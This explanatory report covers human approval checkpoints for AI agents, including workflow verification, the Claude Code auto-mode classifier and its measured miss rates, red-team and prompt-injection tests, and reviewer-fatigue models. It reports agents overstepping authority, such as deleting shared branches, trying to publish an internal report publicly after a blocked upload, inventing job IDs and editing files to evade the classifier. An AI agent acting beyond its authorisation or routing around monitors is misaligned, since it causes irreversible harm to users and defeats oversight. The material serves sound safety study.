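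Some of those facts may not exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same knowledge could now help someone cause harm. An error-free proof completed before the pathogen appeared could still have missed the danger.

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal tries to bring such assumptions into the open. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model W, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification φ, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies φ within W. For an agent A, the claim has the form

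(A, W) ⊨ φ

If the world model includes uncertainty, the proof might show that the probability of harm stays below some limit. Supporters argue that for systems capable of catastrophic damage, a proof would be much better than tests, which can cover only a small sample of situations. Outside experts can also criticise the world model because it is explicit. Melo and colleagues see their work as support for a closely related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want to build AI from components with proven safety properties and run it on hardware that enforces the proven rules.

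Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate model W. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people most want to exclude involve biology, human behaviour and other physical systems too complicated to model or measure accurately enough for strong guarantees. The same objection applies to a bound on the probability of harm, since the bound is also calculated from the model.

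Dalrymple and colleagues already state that their guarantees are relative to the world model, so the disagreement is about how good such models can become. For an airline's booking database, the world model W can be little more than a list of tool contracts, and engineers can test each contract against the software. This is roughly what Soteria assumes. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that designs proteins or gives medical advice, so the critics' case is much stronger there.

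## Proving that a workflow cannot skip its approval step

A company can sometimes prove that its agent never makes a payment without first asking a person, even if it cannot prove that the agent makes only sensible payments. The proof requires a model of the workflow's steps and the order in which they can happen, but not of suppliers or banks.

### How an approval step is built

Telling a language model to "ask before paying" isn't enough, because the model may not comply. Ordinary software has to save the agent's state, hold the payment so that the agent can't make it alone, and resume only when it has a recorded decision.

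Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, includes a short program that does this for expense claims:

1. The program checks that the amount is positive and stores the claim.
2. It reports that the claim is awaiting approval and suspends itself. Cloudflare's service keeps the saved state, so the wait can last for months without an agent running.
3. Someone approves or rejects the claim through a separate function. For an approval, the function records a name and a time.
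4. The program resumes and processes the claim it stored in step 1.

The sample takes the approver's name from whoever calls the function, so a real application would also have to verify the caller's identity. It would also have to handle the case where nobody responds. The guide's basic example waits up to seven days, then continues to the processing step without checking whether an approval came back. A later example checks and stops with an error if the approval is missing. If a timeout returns an empty result, as the later example assumes, a developer who copied the basic one could pay claims that nobody had approved.

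AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a workflow that issues a token and pauses for human approval. A separate approval application receives the token, shows the request to the reviewer, and uses its own credentials to send the reviewer's decision to the workflow. An agent without those credentials can't approve its own request. If nobody responds in time, the workflow can try a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which is usually to block the action.

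Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, has two levels of approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books leave for employees. At one level, called user confirmation, the assistant can look up a leave balance without confirmation, but before it submits a request, the application shows the employee the details with Confirm and Reject buttons. If the employee confirms, the agent submits the request.

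With return of control, the agent only prepares the call. The application shows the employee a form, where they might change a start date that falls on a Sunday, and then submits the request itself. This takes more programming, and an edit can invalidate earlier checks. If an employee with five days left changes a three-day request to 100 days, the leave system has to check the balance again because the agent only checked it against three days.

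### Searching every path

Many developers now lay out an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and arrows show which steps can follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from workflows written in four common frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. A general model checker such as SPIN could make the same checks, but someone would first have to rewrite the workflow in its language, which takes about 60 lines for an eight-node email workflow.

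A payment workflow with five nodes shows how such a check works:

- DRAFT: a language model reads an invoice and prepares a payment. It leads to APPROVE.
- APPROVE: a person sees the payee and the amount. Refusal leads to END. Acceptance leads to PAY, or to EDIT if a revised invoice has arrived.
- EDIT: the model updates the payment. It leads to PAY.
- PAY: a tool sends the money. It leads to END.
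- END: the workflow stops.

The rule is that no payment happens before a review. A verifier turns this rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as events occur. This one has three: q₀ (no review yet), q₁ (a person has reviewed the payment) and q₂ (rule broken). It starts in q₀, where APPROVE moves it to q₁ and PAY moves it to q₂. Once it reaches q₁ or q₂, it stays there.

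The verifier then searches the product of the graph and the automaton, meaning all the reachable pairs of a node and a state:

1. It starts at (DRAFT, q₀). Drafting doesn't affect the rule, so the next pair is (APPROVE, q₀).
2. APPROVE moves the automaton to q₁, which gives (PAY, q₁), (EDIT, q₁) and (END, q₁).
3. EDIT leads to (PAY, q₁), and PAY leads to (END, q₁). The search has already found both pairs, so it ends.

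No path reaches q₂, so the rule holds on every run. If a developer adds an arrow from DRAFT straight to PAY for small invoices, the search finds (PAY, q₀), where paying breaks the rule, and returns the path DRAFT → PAY as evidence. The graph has five nodes and the automaton three states, so the search visits at most 15 pairs. That limit would hold even if the workflow had loops and infinitely many possible runs.

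Agentproof uses this kind of search for its temporal rules, but its rule language cannot require one event to come before another. It checks approvals more simply, by deleting every human node from the graph and searching again from the start. If a sensitive tool is still reachable, some path avoids review. In the example, deleting APPROVE leaves DRAFT with no outgoing edges, so PAY is unreachable and the check passes. Xavier and colleagues prove that whenever the check passes, every path to the tool goes through a human node.

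The missing "before" matters for one of their published rules, "Deploy approval", which requires an approval after each software deployment and before the next one. A workflow that deploys first and requests approval afterwards satisfies this rule. Judging by the published automaton, so does a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval.

### What the tests found

Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, such as an email draft with no arrow to the sending step, and ten had no human node at all. These figures are weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes. A missing human node is also not always a fault. The reported precision for this check is 0.75 with one false positive, which implies that the ten cases comprise three clear violations,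 one false positive and six arguable cases.

The product search found a path where the workflow drafts an email and no human reviews it afterward, a violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. This is its main advantage over a runtime monitor, which can detect a faulty path only when the agent takes it.

Verification is fast. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 arrows. Xavier and colleagues ran the product search only on the small workflows, where it never needed more than 24 pairs, but its running time also grows in proportion to the size of the graph if the rule stays the same.

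A larger weakness is how Agentproof identifies human steps. In LangGraph workflows, it looks for "human" in a node's name by default. It would mistake a real review step called "manager_signoff" for a model call and raise a false alarm. Worse, it could presumably mistake a model call named "humanize_text" for a human step. Xavier and colleagues plan to make it look instead for the markers that make LangGraph pause.

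The search also treats every branch as possible, including ones that the program's conditions rule out, so it can report violations that could never happen. The proof holds only if the arrows show everything the agent can do. If the model in the DRAFT node has the bank password, it can pay from there, whatever the graph shows. The engineering described above therefore has to prevent the model from accessing the payment tool anywhere except at PAY.

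A workflow can pass through a human node even if the person refuses. If a programmer connected the refusal branch to PAY by mistake, the example would still pass both checks. The automaton would need separate events for acceptance and refusal to catch this mistake.

AgentVerify, another early attempt, includes temporal rules for human approval. It treats the language model as a component that might choose any available step, and checks the software around it. Dantas and colleagues list it as an unreviewed preprint and rate it at high risk of bias, a rating they use for problems such as limited evaluation in a single domain. Agentproof is also an unreviewed preprint.

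### When the payment changes after approval

Suppose the reviewer approves a payment of $400 to a supplier. A revised invoice then arrives, EDIT changes the amount to $4,000, and PAY sends it. The run obeys the rule, because a review came before the payment:

∀p: pay. ∃a: approve. a ≺ p

Tsipursky's opinion article *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* gives a similar example. An employee approves an order for machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the shipping address. The scan establishes who approved the original order, but she has not seen the revised order that the agent would now place.

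The approval has to match the payment that the agent actually makes:

∀p: pay. ∃a: approve. a ≺ p ∧ a.answer = yes ∧ a.payee = p.payee ∧ a.account = p.account ∧ a.amount = p.amount

This formula rejects the $4,000 payment, since the only approval was for $400. It also requires that the reviewer answered yes. Someone still has to choose which details the formula compares. If it left out the account, an agent could send the approved amount to an account that the reviewer never saw. One approval could also cover two identical payments, so the payment service should give each proposal a number and accept that number only once.

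Agentproof can't check this formula in advance because its graph contains no amounts. It can make a more cautious check if EDIT cancels the approval by moving the automaton from q₁ back to q₀. The search then finds the path DRAFT → APPROVE → EDIT → PAY and reports a violation. The developer can fix this by sending EDIT back to APPROVE instead of on to PAY. The reviewer then has to approve the payment again after every edit, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. The proof also works only if the developer has marked every step that can change the payment.

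The exact comparison can only be made while the agent is running. *Guarded Commits* proposes that the payment service make it just before sending the money and refuse if the details differ. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) derives a language for rules about an agent's procedure from first-order temporal logic, which can express such comparisons. The search shows before deployment that no route skips the review, and the comparison then ensures that the payment being sent is the one that was reviewed.

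### Why an approval should expire

An approval can become wrong even if the payment stays the same. The company might pay the invoice by another route, the supplier might report that its account is compromised, or the reviewer might lose the authority to approve payments. The stored approval would still match in every detail. A time limit reduces this risk. With t for the time of an event, the formula needs one more condition:

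t(p) − t(a) ≤ 5 minutes

Tsipursky argues that an approval for one payment shouldn't carry over to a later one just because both fall within the same login session. He also argues that a short permission, for example five minutes, is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. An expiry time doesn't replace comparing the details, since the machinery order changed after two minutes, when a five-minute permission would still have been valid.

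This limit is separate from the seven days in Cloudflare's example, which is how long the program waits for an answer. A long wait may be harmless if the reviewer sees current information when deciding, but a long gap between the decision and the payment is riskier because nobody checks the information again before the money is sent.

Short limits mean more requests for the reviewer, so AWS allows standing approvals for routine work. The reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that fit it go ahead. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. Riskier actions should either not qualify or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. A standing approval for all payments would remove the checkpoint, even though the record would still show that somebody had approved.

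### Agents that plan as they go

All of these checks before deployment need a fixed graph. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents plan as they work, in response to what they find. An agent that decides after reading an invoice whether to search the web, write a script or email the supplier has no complete graph to extract. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it is running, and a proof about the old graph doesn't cover the new one.

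As with the monitor on the booking system, a developer can still let the agent plan freely but require every payment to go through a small, fixed workflow with its own approval step. Agentproof could then check that workflow. Cloudflare describes a related arrangement for agents that write their own code, in which the software can hold a call to an outside service until someone approves it.

### What the reviewer sees

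A proof that the workflow always prompts a person for approval can't show that the person understood the request. The stronger formula compares the payment with the details on record, but a reviewer who clicked without reading would leave the same record as one who checked the invoice. Researchers would have to observe reviewers to learn how carefully they read such prompts.

A well-designed approval request can at least make it possible for the reviewer to understand the action. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its sources or the likely consequences. It recommends storing all of this before notifying the reviewer, and highlighting the main factors in the decision because the raw logs are too long to read. But the agent's stated reasoning may be wrong, and a reviewer who relies on it could approve a bad payment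 with more confidence.

Tsipursky suggests testing employees along with the software. In a simulation, an agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes one of its terms. The company can check whether employees notice the change and whether the system cancels the earlier approval.

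## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has tested more than a thousand people in much the way Tsipursky suggests. The test concerned Claude Code, a coding agent that edits a project's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start any program on the user's computer. By default, the agent originally stopped for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

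Users approved nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Users could also turn off the prompts with the --dangerously-skip-permissions setting.

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, a second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It started as a preview for business teams, and an administrator had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. According to Anthropic's later documentation, *permission modes*, auto mode is the default on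 every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual prompts.

### How the classifier decides

Auto mode is a runtime monitor with rules in plain English and a language model as the judge. One of the incidents behind its design began when a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and tried to delete them. Under auto mode, an action passes through up to four steps:

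1. Claude Code checks a fixed list of harmless tools and the user's own rules. Reading and searching files needs no further check, and neither does a command that a narrow rule allows, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
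3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow", with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. It compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user has authorised.

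The classifier should block the branch deletion because it is irreversible and the user never said whether "branches" included the ones on the server. A request authorises only what it states, so anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't influence the classifier's decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file (prompt injection). Separate software scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

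Because of this protection, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up, as agents often did in the retail tests. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. In the March version, a run with no user present ended at that point.

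Users can keep a checkpoint for chosen actions by writing a rule that always forces a prompt. The classifier should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Letting the agent try again avoids many interruptions, but it assumes the problem was the agent's method. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that trying another method can feel like overreach when the person objected to the agent's goal.

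### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set and type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
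| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside: dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With so few false alarms, the limit of twenty blocks should rarely interrupt safe work. If false alarms occurred at random, it would take about 5,000 safe actions to reach twenty.

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards, so it can't show how the classifier handles dangers that people overlook.

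In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) is asking for tidying, but the classifier could treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

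The March article concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people review actions.

### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

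The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
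| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number blocked in this study only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that got past auto mode, a lower share than they caught overall, so the classifier's misses were not easy for people to spot.

The testers also became less reliable as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Claude Code, but Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the late swaps may have gone mostly to testers who clicked through prompts quickly from the start, and fatigue would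 then explain only part of the decline.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its article does not list the dangerous commands or name the vendor. The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. People have less reason to read each prompt when no project of their own is at risk, but they may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

The test was probably also easier for the classifier than real work, because the vendor inserted a command that was clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the task. The classifier is known to be weaker at catching dangerous actions that resemble the user's request. The published results also leave out false alarms.

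Even so, the gap is probably too large for these problems to reverse. If developers at work blocked such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still block only about 41% of them. The study supports Anthropic's claim that its classifier catches more of the obvious dangers than a typical person clicking through prompts. It doesn't compare the classifier with a careful reviewer who sees only a few requests.

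### What a 97% approval rate can show

The approval rates are much weaker evidence of fatigue than the study, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that a rate of 97% still suggests many users are clicking by reflex. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous requests that the user approves, and f the share of safe requests that the user rejects. Then:

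approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d·m

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, two users who treat safe requests the same way would have approval rates less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, even if one catches every dangerous request and the other misses 86% of them, as the testers did. The overall rate depends almost entirely on how people treat safe requests. For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% between March and August doesn't show that users became less careful. The mix of requests may have changed, or Anthropic may have counted them differently.

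Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered everything written in a language such as Python. Some 62% had at some point skipped all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. These figures show that people wanted fewer prompts, but not how well they read the ones that remained. *Let the Agent Do It?* lists pressure to deliver, fatigue, and habit as reasons for repeated approval.

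An independent study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Fewer prompts would not have helped in those 31 cases, because even an attentive user couldn't have seen the danger from the prompt.

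Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that users have not simply stopped reading, and it is one argument for asking them to approve a whole workflow at once. But the two rates measure different decisions. Users refuse a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change, so many of the rejections may be requests for a different design. The 39% therefore doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans.

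### From approving to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

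Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. It therefore argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and there are other possible explanations for the data. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was also the default for new users at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing the setting to suit their preferences.

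The reasons for interrupting don't look much like safety monitoring either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted into categories, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

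An interruption may also come too late to prevent an irreversible step, and it requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask questions. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic recommends training models to do this. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Someone who switches to auto mode may therefore lose some of these questions along with the permission prompts.

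### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

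The comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for riskier projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the agents did just as much damage. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests.

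Anthropic also had two outside companies attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again with further attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because auto mode had little room to improve the result. The average success rate was only 0.09% with every permission check turned off. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, with Codex's automatic reviewer turned on.

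### What still gets through

Independent researchers have found conditions in which the classifier misses far more than 17%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on servers and software systems. The user's purpose was always clear, but the request left open which items it covered, how much it could affect or how risky it was. The agents' responses contained 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

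One cause is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier did not check. When an agent lacked the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that records what exists, with much the same result. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in clean-up tasks, where such edits were most common. Version control can restore the file, but it may not undo what other software has done after reading it.

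The classifier also made many errors on the 160 actions it did judge, allowing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic measured actions from its employees' ordinary work. The test dates from April, before the improvements Anthropic announced in August. It is still relevant because Anthropic designed the classifier to handle vague requests such as "clean up old branches".

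Another weakness comes from judging a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project, the command removes only the temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history. The user asked for the command and its text is the same in both, so neither the classifier nor a person reading the prompt can tell the two cases apart.

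Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% on a broader set of 682 tasks. The researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use.

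Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before approval. The sandbox has no network access and keeps a copy of its earlier state. Caper records what the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to connect, and a language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the copy and gives the agent a reason. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same models, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

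Observing a command's effects helped mainly by preventing false alarms. In a separate test outside Claude Code, the approving model had to predict the effects from the files the command used. Harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

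Caper cuts off the network because it can't take back a message that has left the sandbox, but many real tasks need network access. It also observes only a single run, so a malicious program could behave well until it detects that it is outside the sandbox. Neither set of tasks included an attacker trying to deceive Caper.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He imagines a software package whose instructions include running `uvx fetch-model-files .` before testing. The command looks like an ordinary download, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent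 this, and prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

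## Deciding how many actions a person should review

An agent can ask for approval too often as well as too rarely, because reviewers become less attentive as requests increase, an effect called approval fatigue. Comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents gives a first estimate of how often to ask, but accounting for this fatigue changes the estimate.

### When a review is worth its cost

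Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss it would cause, and d the chance that the reviewer catches it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × H, but the company also pays c, the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. A review is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × H > c

Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong, each wrong refund loses the airline $500, and a review costs $2. If the reviewer catches a fraction d of the wrong refunds, each review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × d × $500, or $5 × d. Reviews save money only if this exceeds $2, which requires catching more than 40% of the wrong refunds. If each wrong refund lost $50,000, catching more than 0.4% would be enough, so even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when the possible loss is very large.

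The rule doesn't account for correct refunds that the reviewer refuses by mistake. If the reviewer refused 3% of correct refunds and each mistaken refusal cost $20 in complaints and extra work, the average cost of a review would rise by 59 cents, and the break-even point would rise to d = 0.52.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention declines during a session. For the nth review, with fatigue starting after 25 reviews, the chance of catching a harmful action is:

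d(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

The reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers d by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th. For the airline's refunds, this gives:

| Review | Chance of catching a wrong refund | Average loss prevented | Net gain after the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 100% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
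| 40th | 70% | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| 55th | 40% | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 65th and later | 20% | $1.00 | −$1.00 |

The break-even point is n = 55, where 1 − 0.02 × (n − 25) = 0.4. The first 55 reviews gain the airline $118.50 in total. If the reviewer checked 200 refunds in the session, the airline would end up $22 worse off than with no reviews, because each review after the 55th loses money.

If every refund carries the same risk and d depends only on a review's place in the queue, stopping at 55 is the best policy. But the simple rule weighs each review's benefit only against that review's own cost. When a review also makes other reviews less effective, the rule sets the number of reviews too high.

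One such case is a queue with unequal risks. Suppose the last request of the day is a refund with a 20% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is $100. After 55 routine reviews, the reviewer has only a 38% chance of catching it. From the 25th onwards, each routine review lowers that chance by two percentage points, which adds $2 to the airline's expected loss. A routine review now has to prevent $4 of loss instead of $2 to be worth doing, so the reviewer should do only 35. The chance of catching the risky refund rises to 78%, and the airline gains $21 overall compared with reviewing 55.

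A long queue may also make the reviewer hurry from the start. Suppose d depends on the total number of reviews, N, and is the same for every review. The net gain is then N × (5 × d(N) − 2) dollars, which peaks at about $76 with 27 or 28 reviews. At 55 reviews, the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong refunds among those reviewed, and the net gain is zero.

In both cases, the harm a review does to other reviews should count against it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates a similar "price of attention" for a person who answers questions from several agents, which is the expected loss from postponing one agent's question to answer another's. It is lower when the agents have plenty of other work, because the person may be able to answer both questions before either agent has to stop.

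### A simulation with 125 coding actions

Turan tested the fatigue model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many hard cases. Some were disguised attacks, such as an encoded command to delete files. Others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and gave each possible error a cost:

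| Turan's label | Cost if allowed automatically | Cost if sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Software rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a Claude model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Any action that scored at or above a threshold went to the reviewer. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant flagging nearly every safe one. This result also depends on the penalty table, in which one missed attack counts as much as 50 false alarms.

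When the reviewer could tire, escalating every action was no longer the safest choice. "Dangerous" here means the 83 actions that either needed approval or should have been blocked.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

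With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. That is more than the 55 in the refund example because this simulation counts only the dangerous actions let through and ignores the reviewer's time, so even a tired reviewer who catches 20% of them is better than no reviewer. Full escalation does worse because the safe actions push dangerous ones further down the queue. If the risk scores were random, escalating everything would be the safest policy in this simulation, so the benefit of escalating less depends on the scores being at least somewhat informative.

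As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not evidence about real people. Nobody fitted the capacity, the rate of decline or the 20% minimum to real reviewers. With a slower decline, the safest policy could be to escalate nearly everything. The result also depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, by the formula, about 52% of them would get through under full escalation, so the reported 57% suggests that more of them came late.

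The percentages also don't measure damage. Of the 83 dangerous actions, 52 only needed approval, and a careful reviewer might rightly allow many of them. The simulation counts these the same as the 31 that should be blocked, although the cost table treats automatically approving one of the 31 as ten times worse.

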